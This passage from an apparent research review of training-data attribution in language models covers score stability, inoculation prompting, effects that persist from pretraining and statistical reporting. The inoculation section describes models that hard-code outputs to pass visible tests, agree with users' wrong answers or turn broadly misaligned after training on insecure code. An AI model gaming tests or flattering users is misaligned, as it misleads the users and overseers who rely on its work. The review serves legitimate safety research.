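They scored 200 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. The prompts affect both the regression and the measured changes, so they repeated the analysis on three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. Comparing the samples gave these results:

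| Quantity | Result across samples |
|---|---|
| Coefficients with the same sign | 77–80% |
| Cosine similarity between sets of coefficients | 0.788–0.808 |
| Features shared by the top fives | 2 to 4 |
| Features shared by the top twenties | 11 to 14 |
| Difference in average score between refusals and helpful answers, in standard deviations | −1.04 to 0.20 |

The broad direction of the coefficients was fairly stable. The top features were less stable, and the difference between the two kinds of training example changed sign. A researcher might conclude from one sample that refusals and helpful answers affect the pattern very differently, and from another that there is almost no difference.

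Completely separate samples would probably agree less. The researchers drew their three samples from the same 5,500 prompts, so any two should share about 36% of their prompts. Scores from two larger sets, with 5,326 and 3,986 harmful prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.862, but the larger set probably contained most of the smaller set's prompts.

The mix of prompts mattered as well as the number. Scores computed with half of the prompts harmless had a rank correlation of 0.627 to 0.721 with scores from the harmful-only sets. The difference between the two kinds of training example was 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 on the large harmful-only sets.

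Some of this instability may come from the regression, which predicted refusals on the largest set with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its coefficients may therefore vary between samples more than the training examples' real effects do. The scores also estimate the result of a single training step, and the researchers didn't check the rankings from different samples against retraining.

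Collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't solve the problem. If an effect varies between prompts with standard deviation τ, and answers to the same prompt add noise with standard deviation σ, the average over m prompts with k answers each has a variance of

τ²/m + σ²/(mk).

Increasing k reduces only the second term. With 44 prompts and a τ of 20 percentage points, the average effect has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many answers we collect. An error that large would matter for an effect as small as the five-point fall in misalignment that Paulo and colleagues got by removing the most influential career advice. Reassuringly, though, they found that scores based on half of their questions worked about as well as scores based on all of them, and that scores from one type of question transferred reasonably well to the others.

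### An instruction that changes what examples teach

Changing the prompts in the training data can also change what a model learns from the same responses. Two papers published in October 2025 introduced a technique called inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning a model on data that shows an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds to the training prompts an instruction asking for that behaviour. When users later prompt the model without the instruction, it shows the behaviour less often than if the developer had left the data unchanged.

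In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on them. The fine-tuned model also answered unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals. When the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered ordinary prompts in English but still often used capitals.

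In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The fine-tuned model answered unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the instruction to speak Spanish to only the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French. The Spanish answers were identical in both cases, but training on them no longer made the model speak Spanish without being asked.

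The technique also reduced the emergent misalignment described in the previous section. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three such data sets, one of which consisted of insecure code. The models gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions but still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked on the insecure code, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed.

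Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested smaller open models on four other problems. In one, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on programming solutions that pass a visible test by returning a fixed value but fail on other inputs. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such code, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly on ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. But the technique can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test where models learned to agree with users' wrong answers, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "Behave" with "Respond".

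Their explanation is that training mostly changes what the model isn't already doing. If training brings the model's behaviour fully into line with the data, then

change on ordinary prompts = k × (rate in the training data − starting rate under the instruction),

where k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time on ordinary prompts and the training data always shows cheating. If k is 1, training without the instruction raises the rate by 95 points, to 100%. If the instruction alone already makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time, only 20 points are left to learn, and the rate on ordinary prompts rises to just 25%.

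The evidence for this formula is mixed. In an artificial task with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues measured k for 32 combinations of traits and instructions, and it was usually close to 1. In four settings with other models, instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But in the programming test, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat, and several still worked. This fits the formula only if k is small, meaning that little of what the model learns under the instruction carries over.

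A small k would also reduce what the model learns from the useful parts of the data. Even with k near 1, an instruction can suppress a wanted trait that usually appears with the unwanted one. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful and empathetic responses, instructing it to be playful during training also prevented it from learning empathy.

In attribution, the instruction is part of the training example, so it changes ∇L(z). If the instruction makes a Spanish answer more likely, the tokens that show the answer is in Spanish have smaller gradients, but the capital letters are still unexpected. Scores computed without the instruction could therefore show the Spanish examples contributing much more to speaking Spanish than scores computed with it. Neither paper reports attribution scores. One could test this directly by computing scores for one ordinary query, with and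 without the instruction in the training data, and comparing the difference with the results of retraining.

The same change to the data can also have opposite effects on different prompts. A Qwen 2.5 model trained with the instruction cheated less on ordinary prompts than one trained without it, but more when explicitly asked to cheat, although this result comes from single training runs. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts brought back the misalignment their inoculation had suppressed. One of these appears in the paper as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another, so it isn't clear whether a request for safe code was enough to bring the misalignment back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4.1 model inoculated in the same way also gave misaligned answers under a harmless system prompt about matching the tone of the user's post.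 A developer who tested only one system prompt could therefore miss broad effects of the insecure code that appear under other prompts.

### Averaging over users

A deployed model serves many people, who ask different questions and want different answers. An example's population score is the average of its scores for each group of users, weighted by the groups' shares:

population score of z = Σ (share of group g) × (average score of z on group g's queries).

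The shares can be shares of people or of queries, and the two may differ a lot if a few people ask most of the questions. Influence scores are linear in ∇f, so averaging the query gradients with the same weights gives the same result as averaging the scores, but in a single calculation. The formula suits a developer who cares about average performance, but not one who wants to protect the worst-served group.

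The small regression from the first section shows how the mix of users can decide whether an example helps. On the earlier query, at x = 1 with a true value of 1, removing A lowers the squared error from 1/36 to 0. Now add a second kind of query, also at x = 1 but with a true value of 1.5. Here, removing A raises the squared error from 1/9 to 1/4. A's contribution is +1/36 on the first kind of query, where it does harm, and −5/36 on the second, where it helps. If a share s of queries are of the first kind, the population score is

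s × 1/36 − (1 − s) × 5/36.

This is positive only if s is more than 5/6. A therefore helps on average even if 80% of queries come from people it harms, because the benefit to each of the others is five times the harm to each of these people. Both groups get the same prediction and differ only in which answer they need.

Knowing the exact shares doesn't guarantee the right conclusion if the scores are estimates. The influence formula estimates A's contribution as +5/108 on the first kind of query and −10/108 on the second. It therefore puts the break-even point at 2/3 instead of 5/6:

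| Share of queries of the first kind | Actual population score of A | Estimated population score of A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.039 | −0.009 |
| 75% | −0.014 | +0.012 |
| 90% | +0.011 | +0.032 |

At 75%, the estimate wrongly suggests that removing A would help. The estimate has the right sign for each group, but it exaggerates A's harm to one and understates its benefit to the other, so the errors add up.

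### When the mix of users changes

A developer who knows an example's effect in each group can adjust for a new mix of users by reweighting the groups. Suppose 90% of the queries in a study are of the first kind, so A does harm on average. If only 60% of real users' queries are of that kind, A has a population score of −0.039 and helps. This adjustment requires no retraining or new answers from the model.

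Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim study this kind of problem for causal effects in general and call it transportability. Changing the weights works if an example's average effect within each group is the same in the study and in the new population, even if the groups differ in size between the two.

The groups should therefore be based on whatever makes the effect vary. In the regression, that is the true value each person needs. Grouping people by age would help only if each age group needed the same mix of true values in both populations. For a language model, the subject of the question or the system prompt may matter more than who the user is. If the study had no system prompt but the deployed product has one, reweighting users won't correct for that difference.

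Even when the correction is valid, small groups make it imprecise. Suppose a group sends 2% of the 1,000 queries in a study but half of the queries in the population. Its 20 queries then get half the weight in the adjusted average. If effects vary as much within this group as among the other users, that average is only about as precise as one from 78 queries sampled in the population's proportions.

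Changing the weights can't help with groups the study never sampled, because there is no measured effect to weight. If the measured quantity is a rate, we can still work out limits on the population effect. Suppose a training example raises the rate of harmful answers by 2 points on average in the sampled groups, which send 90% of queries. Its effect in the remaining group could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so its population effect could be anywhere from −8.2 to +11.8 points. Narrowing that range requires either data from the missing group or a good reason to think it resembles one of the sampled groups.

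The correction also fails if people within a group start to behave differently. In the regression, A helps whenever the true value is closer to 7/6 than to 1, that is, above 13/12. If the people who needed a value of 1 start to need 1.2, A goes from harming them to helping them, even though the group stays the same size. Similarly, language-model users might keep asking about medicine but move from general questions to questions about doses.

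Groups that depend on the model's answers create another problem. Suppose a developer weights the scores by how often people return to the product. Removing a training example may improve the answers for some users and lead those users to return more often, so the weights change along with the effect the developer wants to measure. Groups based on facts fixed before the model answers, such as the language of the first message, avoid this problem.

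The existing experiments give little evidence of how large these problems are in practice. Paulo and colleagues used questions that researchers had written to bring out harmful answers, and Habibi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from safety benchmarks. Neither set is a sample of what people ask a deployed assistant, so neither average describes a real population of users. To compare language or demographic groups, researchers would need queries labelled by group and a way to tell which answers are good for each group. They could then run those queries on models they had already retrained with and without the data in question, which would measure the data's actual effect on the answers each group gets without further training.

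## Do scores hold after further training?

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations, which is called instruction tuning, and often apply reinforcement learning as well. Scores from the pretrained model may not describe the finished one, which was the problem with the Hal passage in the first section. Even within one training run, most texts appear long before the end, and every later step can change what the model learned from them.

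### How later steps change an early effect

Suppose two runs are identical except that one takes an extra step on example z. Its weights then differ from the other run's by a small amount δ = −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. Both runs take their next step on the same batch. Because their weights differ by δ, their gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the curvature of the loss on that batch. After the step, the difference in weights is

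new δ = δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ.

Every later step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind. Along a direction with curvature h, the factor is 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, these shares of the original change remain:

| Curvature | After 50 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.01 | 105% | 272% |

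Training quickly erases a change in a steep direction, because the later data strongly constrain the weights there. In a flat direction, nothing pushes the weights back. To estimate the effect on a query, we multiply the remaining change by the query's gradient at the end of training:

change in f ≈ −η ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_T) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t),

where t is the step on z and T is the last step. MAGIC and SOURCE take the factors in the middle into account, whereas TracIn leaves them out and adds up the immediate effects of the steps. A text can therefore get full credit from TracIn for improving the answer to a query even if later training undoes the improvement.

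If a training example z is in every batch, each step adds a new change to the parameters while older changes fade. The influence function describes the point where the adding and fading balance, so it suits an example that stays in the data until training ends. Fine-tuning usually leaves out the pretraining data, so nothing replaces the changes that fade. If the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 1 in some direction, only 0.5% of the example's effect in that direction remains after 50 steps.

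This calculation leaves out changes in the curvature from batch to batch and as the model learns. It also leaves out the learning rate's usual fall towards the end of training, which slows the decay. With AdamW's running averages, an example also directly affects the steps after the one that used it. The calculation assumes that δ stays small, but δ grows in directions where the curvature is negative. It also grows where the curvature is more than 2/η, because each step then overshoots by more than the original distance. *MathaMAGICal* turned to short windows because growth outweighed decay over a whole run.

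### One passage, read once

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured what happens to the effect of a single passage. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. There were four versions of each run:

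- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced the Beatles' drummer in 1964
- a similar but made-up account of a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington
- random keyboard characters
- no replacement.

They ran all four with each of eight seeds, for 32 runs in total. For each seed, the four models had identical weights until the replacement and then trained on the same data in the same order. The training code was deterministic, so any later difference between the models came from the inserted text.

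Fifty steps after the insertion, the models had clearly learned something from their passages. Speck and Shepard compared the model trained on the passage about Harrington with the one trained on the passage about Nicol. On the Harrington passage, the first model's loss was 0.039 nats lower, so it gave each token about 4% more probability on average. On the Nicol passage, the second model's loss was 0.044 nats lower. Each model had the lower loss on its own passage in all eight seeds.

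By the end of training, neither advantage was detectable. The estimates were 0.0095 nats for Harrington (p = 0.25) and −0.0093 nats for Nicol (p = 0.71). The Harrington result is stronger evidence that the advantage shrank. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final effect of 0.025 nats for Harrington, so it would probably have detected the original 0.039 if that had persisted. For Nicol, the effect had to be 0.079 nats to have the same chance of detection, so the experiment could easily have missed the original effect even if none of it had decayed.

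The Harrington effect probably shrank, since the drop is more than three times its standard error if the errors at the two steps are independent. But the 95% confidence interval for the final effect, calculated from the reported figures, is about −0.009 to 0.028 nats, so the data are consistent with anything from a complete loss of the early effect to 70% of it remaining.

Meanwhile, the weights of the modified and unmodified runs moved further apart. For the Harrington passage, the distance between them was 1.4 after 50 steps, 8.7 after 100, 220 about halfway through training and 237 at the end. It grew by about 3.8% per step between steps 50 and 100. The distance increased even though AdamW shrank every weight slightly at each step, which alone would have reduced it by about a quarter by the end of the run. Steady decay therefore does not describe the weights as a whole, even though the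 effect on the passage faded.

The final distance was about 44% of the distance between unmodified models with different seeds. It was nearly the same for all three inserted texts, including the random characters, so it shows that something disturbed the run but not what the text said. Speck and Shepard also mixed the weights of each modified model with those of its unmodified counterpart in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. The rise was only 3% of the rise for models with different seeds, so the large distance does not mean that the models behaved very differently.

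The choice of control also mattered, because a modified model differed from its unmodified counterpart in the whole 1,024-token text, not just the passage. In one comparison at the end of training, the two differed by a statistically significant 0.052 nats on a passage that the modified model had never read. Comparing two modified models cancels the drift they share.

Speck and Shepard added the passage measurements after planning the study, and they used only one pair of meaningful passages, one model size and one insertion point. They inserted the text early, so its effect could fade over more than 9,000 remaining steps. The effect of a passage inserted near the end might well remain detectable, because fewer steps would follow, at a lower learning rate.

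### Influence that changes sign

An example's effect can also reverse during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that learns the features of eight objects. The network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Early in training, an example about a dog improves the network's predictions about a sparrow, because both are animals. When the network starts to distinguish mammals from birds, the same example makes those predictions worse.

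They measured these changes with a Bayesian influence function. This method samples many slightly different models around a checkpoint and records each one's loss on two examples. The influence is the covariance of the two losses with its sign reversed. A negative influence means the losses tend to rise and fall together, so training on one example should help with the other. Unlike the usual formula, this method doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix or a model at a minimum of the loss.

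Their explanation for the reversals is that the model sometimes switches between two kinds of solution. Let π be the probability that a sampled model uses the new solution. The switch adds

π(1 − π) × (change in mean loss on example 1) × (change in mean loss on example 2)

to the average covariance within each solution. Suppose that covariance is 0.1, and that the new solution lowers the loss on one example by 2 but raises it on the other by 1. When π is 0.01, the total covariance is about +0.08 and the examples help each other. When π is 0.5, it is −0.4 and they interfere. When π reaches 0.99, it is back to +0.08. A researcher with checkpoints only from before and after the switch would see no sign of the reversal.

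When the researchers retrained the small network without the dog, the pattern over time was similar to the method's estimate. They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in training. Removing it affected the network's loss for the cat most around pass 6,000, when the estimated influence also peaked. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier.

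In Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, the estimated influence between opening and closing brackets reversed early in training. For repeated word patterns, it strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. To test whether such timing matters, the researchers trained a separate model with 3 million parameters, giving four times the usual weight to tokens that continue a repeated pattern during one 500-step window per run. The earliest windows delayed or disrupted the development of the attention heads that copy such patterns, while windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made those heads develop sooner. All runs shared the same starting parameters and data order, and the researchers report only one run per window, so it isn't clear how much the best timing would vary with the seed.

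Lee and colleagues point out that methods such as TracIn and SOURCE, which combine effects from the whole run into one score, can hide these reversals. If an example lowers a query's loss by 3 units early in training and raises it by 3 later, its total may be zero. That total could correctly predict the effect of deleting the example from the whole run, but it wouldn't help someone decide when to show the example to the model.

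When training data are shuffled, a new seed moves each example to a different step, so averaging over seeds also averages over the example's timing. But pretraining data always come before fine-tuning data, so averaging over seeds doesn't remove the effect of that order.

### Scores that span pretraining and fine-tuning

To trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a pretraining example, an influence function has to estimate how the example changed the pretrained weights and how much of that change remained after fine-tuning. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) worked this out for two cases in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*.

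In the simpler case, fine-tuning freezes the layers kept from the pretrained model and trains only new layers on top. A change in the frozen layers then affects the answer both directly and by changing what the new layers learn.

When fine-tuning also changes the shared layers, the standard derivation breaks down. If the fine-tuning loss had a single lowest point, training to that point would give the same weights from any start, and the pretraining data would have no effect at all. Neural networks usually end up near where they started, so Chen and colleagues represent fine-tuning as minimising

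fine-tuning loss + α × (distance from the pretrained weights)².

Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the share of a pretraining change that remains is

2α/(h + 2α).

With α = 0.005, the formula keeps 1% of the effect in a direction with a curvature of 1, 50% at a curvature of 0.01, and 100% in a completely flat direction. As in the step-by-step calculation, fine-tuning mostly erases changes in directions that strongly affect the fine-tuning loss. But α is not part of the actual training procedure, so someone has to choose its value, which determines how much of the effect the formula keeps.

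Chen and colleagues checked the scores by removing pretraining examples one at a time and repeating both stages. For CIFAR-10, they pretrained a small network to distinguish birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on the other eight classes. For MNIST, they pretrained on four digits and fine-tuned on the other six. The correlations between estimated and actual changes in the total test loss were as follows:

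| Data | Shared layers during fine-tuning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST | Frozen | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Updated | 0.40 |

Without the curvature correction, the MNIST correlation fell to 0.17. In another experiment, tripling both the fine-tuning data and the number of fine-tuning steps lowered the average size of the scores from 0.22 to 0.15. This fits the idea that more fine-tuning weakens the effect of pretraining, but the scores are estimates rather than results of retraining.

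Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended the approach to language models. Their score is, up to sign,

∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt),

where "pt" stands for the pretrained model and "ft" for the fine-tuned one. They approximate both curvature matrices with EK-FAC. The exact derivative would also include a factor of α. Leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking of pretraining texts, but it means that the scores don't estimate how much of an effect remains.

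In two pairs of models, fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of their original size. This makes it more plausible to assume that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights, but it doesn't show which effects remained, because even a small change can greatly affect behaviour if it is in a sensitive direction.

The researchers tested the scores by asking factual questions of BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, and ranking sentences by their estimated influence on its answers. With little damping, the two-stage method ranked sentences stating the relevant fact higher than BM25 did, and higher than an influence function computed only on the fine-tuned model did. With more damping, its advantage over that influence function nearly disappeared. Even the best results in the test were far from perfect.

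This test is weaker than the retraining in the 2020 study, because the model may not have learned a fact from a sentence that states it. In one case study, for example, a different model answered "China" when asked where fortune cookies came from. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, but it says that they are not a Chinese tradition and describes a very similar cookie from Japan. The article is clearly relevant, but only retraining without it could show whether it made the wrong answer more likely. Bao and colleagues also couldn't compare their method with SOURCE, which can handle several training stages, because its code wasn't available to them.

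### Effects of pretraining data that persist

Studies that change large amounts of pretraining data have found effects that last. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. The filtered models knew much less about the topic, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

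The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant texts. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than the safeguards the researchers had added to unfiltered models after pretraining. This is a demanding test of persistence because the fine-tuning directly opposed the filter's effect, whereas ordinary instruction tuning mostly concerns other subjects. However, the researchers left out formal instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect would change in a typical assistant.

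In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same size with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened after post-training, the training stages that follow pretraining, but didn't disappear.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the fading passage in *Learned, Then Lost*. The final estimate of the Harrington passage's effect was about a quarter of the early one. If the 36-point reduction in misalignment had also shrunk to a quarter, 9 points would remain, which researchers could easily detect. So a large group of documents can have a lasting, measurable effect even if that effect fades at the same rate as a single passage's.

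Differences in general ability can also last. *DAiSy* (2026) tests a method that selects pretraining data during training according to its estimated usefulness. After one to five passes through a set of instruction-tuning data, models with 720 million weights that were pretrained on the selected data still did better than models pretrained on uniformly sampled data. Their average accuracy on seven reasoning tests, with questions in a chat format, was 2.0 to 4.8% higher.

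Further training can even make an effect of pretraining data larger. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to a 1-billion-weight model's pretraining substantially increased its gains from reinforcement learning on the MATH test. Using a 4-billion-weight model instead mainly improved the results before reinforcement learning. The extra text also made pretraining 20% longer, so some of the benefit may come from the additional training rather than the subject matter. Still, measuring the text's value only before reinforcement learning would have missed part of it.

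The order of the training stages also matters. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which removing pretrained behaviours through post-training was harder than the reverse. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that including some post-training data in pretraining helps models retain what they learned from that data when they are later trained on something else. In models with 135 million weights, mixing 1% general text into post-training also improved the balance between learning a new task and retaining earlier abilities.

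These experiments measure the effects of changing the data, not the accuracy of attribution scores for single documents. To test that accuracy directly, researchers could reuse the models from an LDS evaluation, which are already trained on random subsets of the pretraining data. They could fine-tune every model on the same instructions and recompute the LDS with the original scores, without any new pretraining. If the LDS fell, repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds would help distinguish a real change in the data's effects from noise added by fine-tuning.

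### A missing effect may only be hidden

A measured quantity can stop showing an effect that is still present in the model. Suppose some pretraining data raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by 2, from −1 to +1. Safety training then lowers the log-odds by 8, whether or not the model has read those data:

| Stage | Harmful answers without the data | Harmful answers with the data | Difference in rate | Difference in log-odds |
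|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 2 |
| After safety training | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.08 points | 2 |

With 440 sampled answers from each model, we would usually see no harmful answers from either model after safety training and conclude that the data no longer mattered. But if another prompt raised the log-odds by 8, the 46-point difference would return. Measuring the probabilities directly or testing other prompts could reveal this effect without further training.

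Another test is to train the model again on a small amount of related data. Jain and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over an ability, which a little more fine-tuning can remove. Fast recovery alone doesn't prove that the ability was still there, because the model may have learned it quickly from the new data. Checking this requires a comparison with a model that was never trained on the original data, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Those models gained the knowledge much more slowly than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining, which suggests that the safeguards had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

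Evidence from the weights is less conclusive. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the output layers of models before and after post-training and finds that groups of problematic words remain in their structure. This doesn't show that the remaining structure still affects the models' answers. The large weight differences in *Learned, Then Lost* are even harder to interpret, because random characters produced them too.

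An effect can also disappear without the model forgetting anything. The training data in that experiment contained four other mentions of Jimmie Nicol, three of them in a single article about him. If the models were trained on that article after step 200, the ones that hadn't seen the inserted passage could have caught up with the ones that had, and the passage's contribution would then fall.

For the Harrington passage, which had no such duplicates, Speck and Shepard could test for a hidden effect by training the finished models on the passage. For each seed, they would compare the model that had already been trained on it with the one that had been trained on text about Nicol instead. If the first model learned the passage faster, some trace of the earlier training must have remained, even though the loss at the end of training no longer showed it.

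## How should results from one set of training runs be reported?

Studies of training data usually test a handful of trained models on hundreds of prompts. Suppose a developer suspects that 200 forum posts in the fine-tuning data make a model give harmful answers. They train three pairs of models, with the posts included for one model in each pair and left out for the other, and test all six on the same 500 queries. Leaving out the posts lowers the rate of harmful answers by 2 percentage points in the first pair, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, for an average of 6. The precision of that average depends on whether the developer wants to describe these six models or the training procedure that produced them.

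### More queries can't replace more runs

The effect of removing the posts varies between pairs of runs, because of training noise, and between queries. With R independent pairs of runs and Q randomly drawn queries, the variance of the estimated average effect is approximately

run variance / R + query variance / Q.

This leaves out effects specific to one combination of run and query. They usually matter little because their variance is divided by R × Q.

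The developer's three results have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the effect also varies between queries with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of the average effect is 16/3 + 100/500 = 5.53, which gives a standard error of 2.35 points. Ignoring the variation between runs would leave only the second term and give a standard error of 0.45 points.

Three runs give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs, so the 95% interval is wider than the usual two standard errors. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval roughly plus or minus 10 points, or −4 to 16. Ignoring run variation would give an interval of 5.1 to 6.9, and the developer would be confident that the effect is positive when its direction is still uncertain.

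Other combinations of runs and queries, with the same standard deviations, give these results:

| Pairs of runs | Queries | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 2.35 | ±10.1 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 2.31 | ±9.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.84 | ±5.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.34 | ±3.0 |
| 10 | 150 | 1.51 | ±3.4 |

Using a hundred times as many queries barely changes the interval. Ten pairs with 150 queries each require the same number of answers as three pairs with 500 each, and give an interval a third as wide, but training the extra pairs costs far more than generating the answers.

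Vary and colleagues point out that averaging over queries can't remove training noise, because all the queries share the same training run and the noise is correlated across them. If one run happens to produce a more cautious model, that model will be more cautious on many queries. The standard error of 0.45 reflects only the uncertainty about how these particular models would differ on other queries of the same kind.

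The invented standard deviation of 4 points is realistic. It describes the difference between two models, so if their noise is independent, each model has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI coding agents tried to improve a language model with 4 billion weights, reports standard deviations over three training seeds of mostly 1 to 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9.

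*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly with the same data and recipe, changing only the seed. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the error bar that studies usually quote. The researchers had previously compared recipes as if running the same one twice would give the same score.

A large test set can produce an apparent finding that disappears with more training runs. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares explanation methods for models that estimate where a person is looking. In one comparison with three seeds, an interval based on resampling the images excluded zero, but a test across seeds was far from significant. With five seeds, neither analysis found a reliable difference. In another comparison from the same experiment, the interval across seeds was about six times as wide as the one across images.

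Few runs also limit what a significance test can show. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three runs each, and every run of one method beat every run of the other. A t-test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008, but an exact rank test gave 0.10. That is the lowest p-value the rank test can give with three runs per method, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them are this extreme. The t-test can give smaller values because it assumes that results are normally distributed across runs, but six runs are too few to check that assumption. With five runs per method, the rank test could give a p-value as low as 0.008.

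### Resampling runs and queries together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that accounts for both kinds of variation. They also released 25 versions of the language model BERT that differ only in their starting weights and data order. The method works as follows:

1. Put the results in a table with a row for each query and a column for each run.
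2. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw the rows in the same way.
4. Calculate the average effect in the resampled table.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times and use the spread of the averages as the measure of uncertainty.

If each changed model has a counterpart from the same seed or checkpoint, step 2 draws the two as a pair, so any variation they share cancels out. If the two sets of models are unrelated, step 2 draws runs from each set separately. When researchers have fine-tuned each pretrained model several times, they average over those fine-tuning runs first.

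Sellam and colleagues used the method to test a change to the training data. They built systems on top of BERT that work out which person a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely each system's gender bias across 60 occupations correlated with the real gender balance of those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, and from 0.0 to 0.4 after further training on text with randomly swapped pronouns. Each further-trained model started from one of the originals, so the models could be compared in pairs, and the correlation fell by an average of 0.162 (p = 0.001). Because the two ranges overlap, someone with only one model of each kind could have concluded that the new data increased bias.

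They then asked whether using the swapped text throughout pretraining would reduce bias more than adding it at the end. The average correlation was lower, at 0.192 compared with 0.256, but the strength of the evidence depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

If the random seeds had been the only source of uncertainty, this study could have supported a confident claim. Its main limit was that it covered only 60 occupations. The developer with the forum posts has plenty of queries but too few runs.

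The Multi-Bootstrap can't make up for missing runs, and the proof that it works applies only when there are many runs and many queries. With three pairs of runs, a random draw has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of picking the lowest result all three times. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so if we ignore the queries, it stretches from the lowest result to the highest, which is 2 to 10 points for the forum posts. Each result is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true median only 75% of the time.

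### Crossed designs

In their study of bad advice, Paulo and colleagues retrained on each filtered data set with every combination of four initializations and three data orders. They describe these twelve combinations as twelve seeds, but the runs are not independent, because three runs share each initialization and four share each data order.

If one initialization makes a model more prone to misalignment under every data order, the twelve runs contain only four independent draws of that influence. The variance of their average is

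initialization variance / 4 + order variance / 3 + combination variance / 12,

where the last term covers variation that is specific to one pairing of initialization and order. If all the variation came from initialization, the design would be worth four independent runs. If it all came from particular combinations, the design would be worth the full twelve.

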